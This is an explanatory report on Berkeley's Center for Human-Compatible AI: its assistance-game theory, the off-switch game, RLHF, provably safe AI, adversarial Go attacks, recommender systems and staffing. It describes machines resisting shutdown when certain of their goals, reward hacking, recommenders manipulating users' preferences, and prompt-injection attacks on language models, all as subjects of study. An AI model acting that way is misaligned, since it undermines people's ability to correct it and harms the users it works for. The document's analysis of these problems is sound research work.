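# The Center for Human-Compatible AI after the rise of language models

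## What the centre set out to do

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on keeping artificial intelligence under human control, including systems that may one day make better decisions than people do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, founded it in 2016. CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) dates the launch to 29 August 2016. A grant from the funder Open Philanthropy provided most of the launch funding.

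The centre's subject was already called value alignment. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, explained it as training AI systems to understand what a person really wants, instead of relying on what programmers put in at the start. Russell set a stricter standard, saying in a statement reprinted by TerraSwarm (2016) that control over machines more capable than people would take "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions".

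Four years later, *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) gave the centre's aim as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", and *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeated the sentence unchanged. Russell meant to change mainstream AI research. The centre's researchers sent most of their papers to the big mainstream conferences rather than to gatherings of safety specialists, and Russell wrote their ideas into the fourth edition of his textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use. The centre was therefore trying both to develop a theory and to persuade the field to adopt it, and it could succeed at one and fail at the other.

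At least on the surface, the field took a different direction from the centre. Today's AI assistants are mostly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a language model to produce answers people rate highly. There are at least three possible explanations. The centre's ideas may have been wrong, other groups may have adopted them under other names, or a rival method may have attracted more people and money. Choosing between these explanations requires a fairly exact account of the centre's ideas.

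### The standard model and its replacement

In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, which holds that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People choose the objectives, and the machine works out how to achieve them. A route planner, for instance, is given a cost function and looks for the route that minimises it. Control theorists also minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise profit or welfare, so his criticism extends well beyond AI.

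Russell argues that people can almost never write down what they want completely and correctly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the founding paper of the centre's main line of work, gives two examples. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, with disastrous results. A vacuum robot in Russell's textbook earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Somebody can notice what the vacuum robot is doing and rewrite its reward. Russell expects no such second chance with a sufficiently capable machine, because a fixed objective gives it reason to gather resources and fend off anyone who might interfere.

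His present-day example is social media. Algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks can show people what they like, but they can also change people until their clicks are easier to predict. In the essay, Russell wrote that this effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, but in the 2020 progress report he stated without qualification that it had driven a movement toward extremes.

Where did the definition go wrong? Russell thinks AI researchers copied it from humans, for whom it is perfectly reasonable, since people are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Machines are not. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted, he proposed a different word for what people should want from machines. They are *beneficial* to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve *our* objectives. His book *Human Compatible* (2019), written for general readers, turns this into three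 principles:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to bring about what humans prefer as far as it can.
2. At the outset it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The final source of evidence about them is what humans do.

The second principle is the unusual one. AI researchers had accepted since the 1980s that a machine is uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, yet they mostly went on treating the objective as known. They could justify this technically, because uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to a machine that can never learn more about it. If such a machine thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −4 to its user, it should behave exactly as though the action were worth 3. Averaging fails only when more evidence about the objective can still arrive, because asking, waiting or watching may then be better than acting on the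 average. Russell therefore sees the main difference between his model and the standard one as the flow of information about preferences from people to machines while the machines are running.

### From reinforcement learning to the assistance game

Reinforcement learning is the purest form of the standard model. The designer describes a world as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. The reward function has to include everything the designer cares about. The machine then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

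Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If somebody walks to the kitchen every morning and makes coffee, many reward functions would make that the best thing to do, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. Later algorithms narrow the choice with extra assumptions, often that the person is "noisily" expert and picks better actions more often than worse ones. An assumption about how a person with given wants will act is called a *human model*, and every method in this family needs one.

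Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with having a machine watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. The first is that a robot that copies a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by defining the robot's objective as reward *for the human*. The second, harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes people act as though nobody were watching, so it leaves no room for teaching or asking questions. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A decent teacher also shows where the spare beans are and what to do when the pot has stood on the hotplate too long, and a decent pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

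Their answer was to make the person and the machine players in one game. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and the name *assistance game* came later. Formally it is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle .$$

Here $S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human H and the machine R (for "robot"). $T$ gives the probability of each next state. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, encodes what this human wants. $R$ is the reward function, which depends on θ, and $P_0$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.

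Play begins with a draw from $P_0$. The human sees θ and the machine does not, though both know the distribution it came from. At every step both see the current state and choose their actions, each sees what the other did, and the world moves on. Both collect the same reward, but the machine cannot read off its size, since that would give θ away. In the notation of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, a human policy $\pi_H$ and a machine policy $\pi_R$ together earn

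$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the expected discounted sum of the shared reward. (The $T$ above the sum is the number of steps, not the transition rule.) There is one return for two players. The human's policy may depend on θ, while the machine's may depend only on what it has seen so far. θ can stand for nearly anything: in a programming task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, it could be the set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

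The human has a reason to teach the machine, even though the definition doesn't mention teaching. An example from the 2016 paper illustrates this. A person wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The machine then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples, and the machine assumes that she chooses whatever is worth most to her on her own turn.

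| Human makes | Worth | Machine then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples are worth 0.02 more than one of each, but they would show the machine only that θ is below 0.5. Its best estimate would then be 0.25, and it would make only staples. If the human makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the machine's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), whereas a person acting for herself alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. At the lower limit, a total of 92 staples over both turns is worth the same as 51 of each, so 92(1 − θ) = 51.

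The example also shows that the same action can mean different things. The machine should read one paperclip and one staple as "exactly 0.5" if the human is acting alone, and as "somewhere near the middle" if she is teaching. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that what the machine should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. The paper still uses the 2016 approach, in which the machine keeps an explicit probability distribution over candidate goals and updates it after every human action.

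Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a single-player decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The machine can therefore forget the history of play without doing any worse, as long as it keeps the current state and its belief about θ. They also simulated a robot learning where the rewards were on a grid, with an algorithm playing the human. Over 500 random settings of the reward, demonstrations designed to teach did better than "expert" demonstrations on all three of the paper's measures. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good spots. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later reduced the computation needed to solve these games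 by an exponential factor. In larger games, they also found that the simulated human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as lessons.

A best pair of policies assumes that both players have settled their strategies in advance, but nobody can program the human, as the 2016 paper acknowledges. A designer who wants a working assistant has to choose a fixed model of the human and compute the machine's best response to it, and the assistant will be only as good as that model. For years it was unclear whether anyone could do this computation outside small games.

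Much of this was in print before the centre existed. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues defined the hidden-goal Markov decision process in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). In it, a person picks a goal from a finite list and an assistant sees everything except the goal. The two share a reward, and the assistant works out the goal from the person's actions. They tested it on real users in two game-like environments, and on the problem of predicting which computer folder someone is trying to reach. The assistants saved people a substantial amount of work. They also proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world contains no randomness, which means computer scientists regard it as intractable in the worst case. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the 2014 and 2016 papers jointly with introducing assistance games. The 2016 Berkeley paper made the human a player who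 can decide to teach the assistant, whereas Fern and colleagues had treated the person's policy as a fixed part of the environment.

### The off-switch game

The centre's best-known result, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), reduces the assistance game to a single decision. The paper starts from Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even without a survival instinct, a machine has a reason to resist shutdown if being switched off would keep it from achieving its goal. In 2015, Nate Soares and others had tried to write a utility function that would make a machine tolerate an off switch, but at best they got a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

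In the game, the machine can take an action worth some amount $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the machine has only a belief about it. The machine moves first. It can act without asking, which yields $U$. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human, who either allows it, which yields $U$, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

For example, a household robot might be about to throw out a box of old papers. With probability 0.8, the papers are junk and clearing them is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.2, something in the box matters and throwing it out is worth −20.

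| Machine's choice | Junk (0.8) | Not junk (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to a human who errs with probability ε | 10(1 − ε) | −20ε | 8 − 12ε |

Deferring to a faultless owner is worth 8, twice as much as acting, because the owner stops the robot in exactly those cases where it would have done harm. The robot's goal is to do well by the owner, so it should leave the switch alone. The paper's first theorem generalises this. With a rational human, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice equals the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected harm from the bad ones (0.2 × 20 = 4). It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to both kinds of case. This is the old result that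 free information never hurts a decision-maker, where the information is the human's decision whether to switch the robot off.

If the owner mistakes junk for important papers with probability ε, and important papers for junk with the same probability, the value of deferring to her falls to 8 − 12ε. Deferring is still better than acting when ε is below 1/3, but above that the robot serves her better by not asking.

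The surer the robot is, the less human error it should tolerate. If the probability of junk rises from 0.8 to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the error rate at which the robot should stop deferring falls from one in three to about one in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a machine certain of what the human wants will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Such a machine gains nothing from asking, so the smallest chance of human error is enough to make it bypass the switch.

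The human's choice also has to depend on what is in the box. If she let the robot proceed with probability $p$ regardless of the contents, waiting would be worth $4p$, which never exceeds the 4 from acting. The robot in this model defers because the human probably knows something about the contents, not because she has authority.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, the human errs more often when less is at stake, letting the action go ahead with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β = 10, the owner of the papers would wrongly save junk 27 per cent of the time but let important papers go only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 5.4, still more than 4. That part of the paper also assumes that the machine's belief about $U$ follows a bell curve, which a junk-or-not belief does not. *A Game-Theoretic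 Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed both restrictions and showed that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recast the problem as one in which an imperfectly rational human sends the machine messages about her preferences. They again found that the machine leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

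The machine's uncertainty is necessary, but more of it is not always better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also calculated that when a designer makes the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it defers more readily and gets less done, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The machine should be as uncertain as the evidence supports, which is hard for whoever sets its initial beliefs to get right. Russell's 2020 progress report calls the result a partial solution because a machine with a badly chosen prior can become wrongly certain and resist being switched off.

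### Treating a written reward as evidence

The centre had a companion idea for designers who cannot have a person standing by. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as a command. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. In one version she gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She has never thought about lava, and neither her test maps nor her reward function includes it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava. A robot using the paper's method instead infers what Alice could have meant, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour *in the settings they had in mind*. On maps without lava, a reward that punishes lava and one that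 ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the robot treats both as possible. It then plans for the worst of the possible rewards and goes around the lava. Planning for their average would discard the uncertainty. In simulated grid worlds, robots using this method avoided lava far more often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no sensor for lava. The method struggled when a classifier trained on the three known terrains had already labelled the lava as one of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that the same caution would keep a robot away from an unexpected pot of gold, and their experiments covered only small worlds with simple linear rewards.

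### How language models learn from ratings

The systems that overtook this programme began from a different place. A language model is a large neural network, and its first stage of training, *pretraining*, consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet. The result can write fluently about almost anything. But predicting what comes next on a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out. Their team at OpenAI took the pretrained model GPT-3 and tuned it in three steps, which became the template for RLHF:

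1. Contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts and contractors ranked them. The team fitted a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model then answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher.

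Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose the tuned model's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the tuned models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. The team noted that these were the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, not any broader notion of human values.

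RLHF has a good deal in common with an assistance game. The objective comes from what people do, in this case how they rank answers, much as in Russell's third principle. But RLHF also differs from an assistance game in two ways that are visible without any theory.

One difference between assistance games and RLHF is the person's role. In an assistance game, she takes part in the task, and whatever she does both advances it and gives the machine information. In RLHF, the feedback comes from outside the task. A contractor, usually not the eventual user, ranks answers to someone else's prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues draw the same contrast.

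The other is that RLHF contains no explicit belief about the user's goal. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and tuning trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. This has the same form as the standard model, except that engineers fit the objective to data instead of writing it by hand. A tuned model may well infer what a user wants from the wording of a prompt, and may even generate a clarifying question. But the procedure contains no probability distribution over θ that a designer could inspect or apply the off-switch theorem to.

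## How the centre's research changed between 2016 and 2026

CHAI's own record of its research is detailed up to about a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but patchy for the years in which language models came to dominate the field. Russell and his staff produced progress reports in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and apparently none since. CHAI's *Research*, a list of publications going back to 2016, stops at 2023 for the centre's core topics. After that there are only short news items, mostly undated, and announcements of an annual workshop.

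### A fixed mission and a changing idea of proof

In the 2023 report, Russell said the centre's objective was to find the means to "reorient the general thrust of artificial intelligence (AI) research towards provably beneficial systems". This is close to the wording of 2020. On its website, CHAI now says it is devoted to "re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles". The organisers of CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) wrote that the centre had "advanced the technical foundations for safe and beneficial artificial intelligence". They left "provably" out of that sentence but listed "provably beneficial AI" first among the poster topics.

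For ten years the centre has aimed to rebuild the foundations of AI rather than repair particular systems, but what Russell meant by "provably" seems to have shifted. In the 2020 report, he wrote that machines uncertain about human preferences defer to people and are provably beneficial "under some conditions". He had in mind theorems about an idealised player, like the one in the off-switch game. By 2023 he was asking for a proof that a given AI system will work across a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones. A theorem about assistance games can't supply that proof, because it covers only machines that play the game well, and a neural network trained to play it may play badly.

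The 2022 report is little help in dating the change because Russell's text in the opening pages repeats the 2020 version almost word for word, including a reference to the centre's "first four years".

### What the centre planned in 2020

For the 2020 report, Russell and his staff selected fourteen works. Seven were about assistance games or learning what people want, and three were books. The other four dealt with sharing control of an AI system among people who disagree, cooperation between programs that can inspect one another, existential risk, and attacks on AI systems trained to play games.

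Some of the seven went well beyond the basic assistance game. Smitha Milli and colleagues had studied how obedient a robot should be, and found that a robot serves its user best by obeying some orders and not others. Russell concluded that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce AI systems that sometimes ignore instructions. Rohin Shah and colleagues had shown that a machine can learn about preferences from a single snapshot of the world, without watching anyone act. For example, if a vase has stood unbroken in a busy hallway for years, people have probably taken care to walk around it. Initial experiments with real people instead of simulated ones confirmed that people are more complicated than the simple models of them, though Russell thought progress was still possible.

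The plans for the following years began with basic open questions in the theory of assistance games: whether engineers can design a machine's perception separately from its decision-making, whether a machine can learn to play without an explicit model of the game, and how it should behave when it is far more capable than the person it is helping. Russell also wanted to extend the games to many people and many machines, and to turn them into working technology. He thought AI researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard model until they had convincing evidence that something else could replace it in practice. He named recommender systems, digital assistants, personal robots, financial advisers and interactive design tools as possible demonstrations. He did not name language models, although digital assistants now seem close to them.

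### Five lines of research, and a count

Russell opened the 2023 report by calling ChatGPT a turning point that had moved the promise and dangers of AI out of hypothetical debate. He then named five lines of research for the year: assistance games, recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among several agents, and social impacts. Language models were not on the list, and he mentioned them mainly as a reason to want provable safety, because nobody designs such a model in the traditional sense or knows the principles on which it works.

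A small count suggests that CHAI's research included language models, though they were hardly its main subject. The table covers the papers in CHAI's publication list that have Russell as an author, for 2021 and 2023, the calendar years on either side of ChatGPT's release. Limiting the count to Russell's papers excludes a lot of unrelated work by affiliates, such as papers on financial markets, but it also misses much of the work by students and other faculty. Each paper counts once, under the subject its title suggests and in the year the list gives. Papers on attacks against language models count as language-model papers. The count omits interviews and the list's later sections, on subjects such as cognitive science and interpretability.

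| Subject | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance games, reward learning and imitation | 5 | 1 |
| Language and other generative models | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness of other systems | 0 | 1 |
| Multi-agent work | 2 | 1 |
| Recommender systems | 1 | 0 |
| Policy, social risks and general overviews | 4 | 2 |
| Other, mostly reinforcement learning and planning | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

These counts are so small that one paper can noticeably change them. A study of how far data can determine a reward function counts as 2022 here because the list uses its preprint year. The 2023 progress report uses its conference year, which would change the 1 in the top row to a 2. With that caveat, Russell's own papers moved away from learning what people want and towards finding out how trained systems fail. Both papers on generative models and the one on robustness are about attacks.

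The fall in reward learning did not extend to the wider centre. Not counting duplicates, the list's section on value alignment and inverse reinforcement learning has 23 papers for 2021 and 21 for 2023. The subject matter did change. None of the 2021 titles mentions RLHF, but four of the 2023 titles do, so part of the centre's network had begun studying the method that overtook it.

Assistance games themselves had become scarce before ChatGPT. In the sections counted here, the last titles that name them are from 2020. This matters for any story in which language models pushed the centre's main idea aside, because the centre's own researchers had apparently slowed down on it two years earlier. (A title is a crude guide, of course, and a paper can use the framework without naming it. *AssistanceZero*, in 2025, was an explicit return to the subject.)

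The progress reports don't show whether total output rose or fell, because they count papers by different groups of people over different lengths of time. The 2022 report lists 54 papers by "CHAI researchers" over eighteen months, and the 2023 report lists 32 by "CHAI student researchers" over twelve months.

CHAI's news items give a rough idea of its mix of research after 2023. Around 2024, it announced papers on preferences that change, weaknesses in learning from human feedback, and how to regulate advanced AI agents. It also announced work on using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to combine feedback from people who disagree, which continues the 2020 plan to move from one human to many.

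The annual workshop has grown. *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first one to 5–6 May 2017. Thirty people took part that year, 150 (online) in 2020, and more than 200 in both 2023 and 2024. The organisers planned to invite about 250 for June 2026. The 2023 programme listed eight subjects, the first being the alignment of language models and the second human value learning. For 2026, CHAI suggested fifteen poster topics. "LLM safety and guardrails" is second, and assistance games share an entry with human-AI collaboration. Formal verification, program synthesis, probabilistic programming and structured safety cases each have their own entry. This list fits the shift towards proof in the 2023 report, but a call for posters is weak evidence of what CHAI itself is working on, since adding a topic takes no effort.

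### Provably safe AI

The work on proof began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On 7–9 October that year, the centre held its first government-funded workshop, with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The 51 participants in Berkeley included specialists in AI, programming languages, control theory, statistics and safety engineering, as well as lawyers, philosophers and people from industry and government. Russell described their task as producing a research agenda for building and deploying "verifiable, well-founded AI systems".

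A companion workshop met online to discuss ethical principles, human-centred design and governance. The Berkeley group took the engineering half of the problem, which was how to build an AI system that behaves as people have decided it should. This differs from an assistance game, in which the machine learns what people want while working for them, because people settle at least part of that question beforehand.

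Russell had been unhappy with the foundations of machine learning for some time, and in the 2020 report he complained of a "gaping hole at the center of AI research". He meant that AI had no solid theory of why a machine should know things, reason and plan, rather than learn one enormous rule that turns its past observations into actions. He hoped that such a theory would help engineers build systems from separate parts with clear meanings, which is very different from how large language models are built.

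*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell co-wrote with Dalrymple, Skalse and others, generalized the proof-based approach into a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

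Suppose the AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification might require the chance of blood sugar falling below a dangerous level in any week to stay under one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the system keeps within that limit for every meal pattern the model allows. If the proof succeeded, nobody would need to understand how the system works internally.

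The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the model omits exercise, a patient could collapse after a run even though the proof is flawless. Assistance games have the same kind of weakness, because a theorem about deference holds only if people behave roughly as the designer's human model assumes. An insulin pump also has a narrow job, whereas a general assistant acts on people, markets and computer networks. Building a world model good enough to support proofs about all of those would be an enormous scientific achievement.

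CHAI researchers' proposal to prove that machines meet a specification has to be reconciled with the centre's original argument. At the head of its publication list, CHAI states that "any initial formal specification of human values is bound to be wrong". The two positions are compatible if the specification only rules out certain harms and does not try to capture everything people care about. "Never let blood sugar fall this low" is much easier to write down than "give the patient a good life". But such a proof would leave most of the value-learning problem unsolved, because it can show that a machine will avoid the listed harms but not what the machine should be trying to do.

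### Beating superhuman Go programs

The centre's most widely reported technical result of these years was a way to reliably beat Go programs, which had been far better than the best humans since the late 2010s. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, presented it in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs". The 2022 version of the paper had claimed only "Professional-Level" opponents in its title.

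An adversarial policy is a player trained to beat one particular opponent, and it need not be good at the game in general. Gleave and colleagues had used such policies against simulated robots in 2020 and found serious failures in control systems that looked sound under other tests. The Go result was more striking because the opponents were so strong. Russell called the winning method a "silly strategy that no human would fall for".

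He concluded in the 2023 report that these programs do not really understand Go in the traditional sense. That depends on what understanding means, and a critic could reply that human experts have blind spots too, but nobody has searched for them by having a computer play millions of games against the experts. He also concluded that every kind of deep-learning system, including language models, has severe vulnerabilities and fails unpredictably. One board game can't establish this, but the centre's two 2023 papers on attacking generative models support it somewhat. Sam Toyer and colleagues collected attacks from an online game in which players try to take control of a language model through the text they give it, and Luke Bailey and colleagues found images that control what a generative model does.

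The narrower lesson from Go is hard to dispute. A system's average performance, however good, does not show how badly it can do against someone looking for its weaknesses. Russell took this as an argument for systems that one can prove things about, but it does not favour assistance games over RLHF. A deep network trained to play an assistance game may have similar weaknesses, which a person or another program could find. The Go work helps explain why the centre's interest in proof grew while its papers on assistance games became rarer.

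### Recommender systems and preferences that change

In 2020, Russell put recommender systems, which include the algorithms behind social media feeds, first on his list of places to try out a replacement for the standard model. The research that followed was largely about a problem that the original assistance game leaves out.

Recommendations change the people who receive them, a problem Russell had seen in social media. Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that choosing a recommender means choosing how it will affect its users' preferences. According to CHAI (2022), training a system to do well over a long period gives it a direct incentive to manipulate people.

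A made-up example shows where the incentive comes from. A reader gets 5 units of satisfaction a day from a varied feed. A narrow feed gives her only 3 a day at first, but after ten days her tastes have adapted to it and she gets 8. A system that plans one day ahead will always show her the varied feed, since 5 is more than 3. A system that plans thirty days ahead will show her the narrow feed, since it gives her 190 units over that period and the varied feed gives her 150.

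| Feed over 30 days | Scored by her tastes at the time | Scored by the tastes she began with |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | 150 | 150 |
| Narrow | 190 | 90 |

Planning ahead and counting her satisfaction as it arises is enough to make the system manipulate her, even if no one programs it to. Yet the narrow feed is much worse by the tastes she started with.

The original tastes may not always deserve priority. A music course also changes what a person enjoys, and few people would call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues recommended that designers estimate, before release, how a recommender would shift preferences, judge whether the shifts are undesirable, and train the system to avoid those that are. They gave no formula for judging the shifts, so designers have to do this hard part themselves.

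The example also exposes a gap in the assistance game. In the 2016 definition, the reward parameters θ never change during play, so a machine can learn about them but can't alter them. Real preferences do change, and a machine can alter them. In the 2020 report, Russell conceded that "Version 0" of his model assumed stable preferences, and that machines built on it might freely modify what people want. Making the machine uncertain about θ does not help, since it could remove the uncertainty by making the person simpler. Carroll, Russell and others later took up the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which CHAI announced around 2024. By then the problem was no longer limited to recommenders, since it applies to any assistant that people talk to every day.

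This line of work also took the centre into law and policy. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist there, helped write a brief for a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms are liable for what their algorithms recommend. The brief argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, not on the type of algorithm it used, because a rule against certain algorithms would discourage people from inventing better ones. Russell also pressed European negotiators to treat recommender systems as "high-risk" in the EU's draft AI Act. The 2023 report lists dozens of meetings with officials, from Singapore to Argentina, and says the centre had long discussed policy in the abstract but now had to deal with it in practice.

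### Agents that ask for help

A more recent group of papers is closest in spirit to the off-switch game. Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Mohamad Danesh presented *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* at a workshop in 2024. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. In a standard example, a video-game character is trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right. It may learn to run right instead of to get the coin, and no one will notice until a level has the coin somewhere else.

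Trinh and colleagues asked whether it helps to let the agent call on a mentor when it is uncertain. CHAI summarised the answer as "mostly yes", but said the current methods have substantial weaknesses.

The same four researchers generalised the problem in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They call it Learning to Yield and Request Control, in which an agent has to learn a strategy for when to act on its own and when to turn to an expert. They built an open-source benchmark with a variety of environments, proposed a new way to validate such strategies, and compared several learning methods on the benchmark.

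Deciding when to ask an expert for help is simple when the numbers are known. Suppose success at a task is worth 10, the expert succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and each request carries a penalty of 1. Asking is then worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ on its own can expect $10p$, so it should ask whenever $p$ is below 0.85. To apply this rule, the agent only needs a good estimate of $p$.

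That estimate is difficult to get, especially in cases of goal misgeneralisation. The character that has learned to run right may easily reach the right-hand end of a new level. If it measures its competence by the goal it has actually learned, it will put $p$ near 1 and carry on past the coin. An agent can be confident and wrong, like a robot with a badly chosen prior, and then it won't ask for help when it most needs it.

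These agents keep one part of the centre's original idea, deference under uncertainty, but drop the other, inferring a reward. A help-seeking agent needs no probability distribution over what the person might want. It can hand control to the expert for a difficult stretch and then take it back without having learned anything about why she acted as she did.

This makes the approach much easier to use with existing technology, because an engineer can add a rule for asking to almost any trained network, even one without an explicit representation of anyone's goals. But it loses the reason for deference that made the off-switch game interesting, which is that the owner's decision carries information about what she wants. In the simple calculation above, the agent asks because a designer has fixed the value of success and the penalty for a request. If the penalty rises from 1 to 10, the agent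 never asks.

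## Who joined, who left and who paid

The centre's staff changed, although it stayed about the same size. That turnover could explain why its work moved from assistance games towards proofs and the failures of trained systems, but so could a change of mind.

In April 2022, Russell counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them PhD students) and a staff of 5. In May 2023, he reported that the centre had added 3 postdocs, 4 affiliates and 2 graduate students over the past year. The later figures below are counts of the entries in *Our People*, the staff list on CHAI's website, as of September 2026.

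| | April 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty investigators | 9 | 10 |
| Affiliates | 18 | 30 |
| Graduate students and postdocs | about 30 | 28 |
| Staff | 5 | 9 (3 administrative, 6 research) |

The two columns are only roughly comparable. Russell's figures come from the recycled opening pages of the 2022 report, so they may be older than their date. He also didn't say whether staff included research scientists.

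Only the number of affiliates has clearly grown, and most affiliates work elsewhere in their own fields. They include a sociologist who has studied the politics of wine classification, a judge who joined the California Supreme Court in 2015, and a roboticist who is also an exhibited artist. They give the centre a wider range of advice and contacts, but their number is a poor measure of its research.

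The intake of PhD students is a better measure, and it has shrunk. Of the students on the 2026 list, 8 started in 2020 or 2021, 6 in 2022 or 2023, and 4 in 2024 or 2025. The first figure matches Russell's report of 8 new graduate students in the eighteen months to the end of 2021.

However, CHAI is slow to update the list. Its entry for the psychologist Tania Lombrozo still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as a future event. According to the list, Andrew Critch, the centre's first research scientist, runs a company called Encultured AI. But according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker he helped to set up, he runs a different company, HealthcareAgents, and has a part-time post at the centre. The entry for Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director, places her at Eleos AI Research in the heading and at OpenAI in the text below. Two students who started in 2019 are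 still listed as current, and none of the alumni has a leaving date after 2024, though other people have almost certainly left since then.

### Where the alumni went

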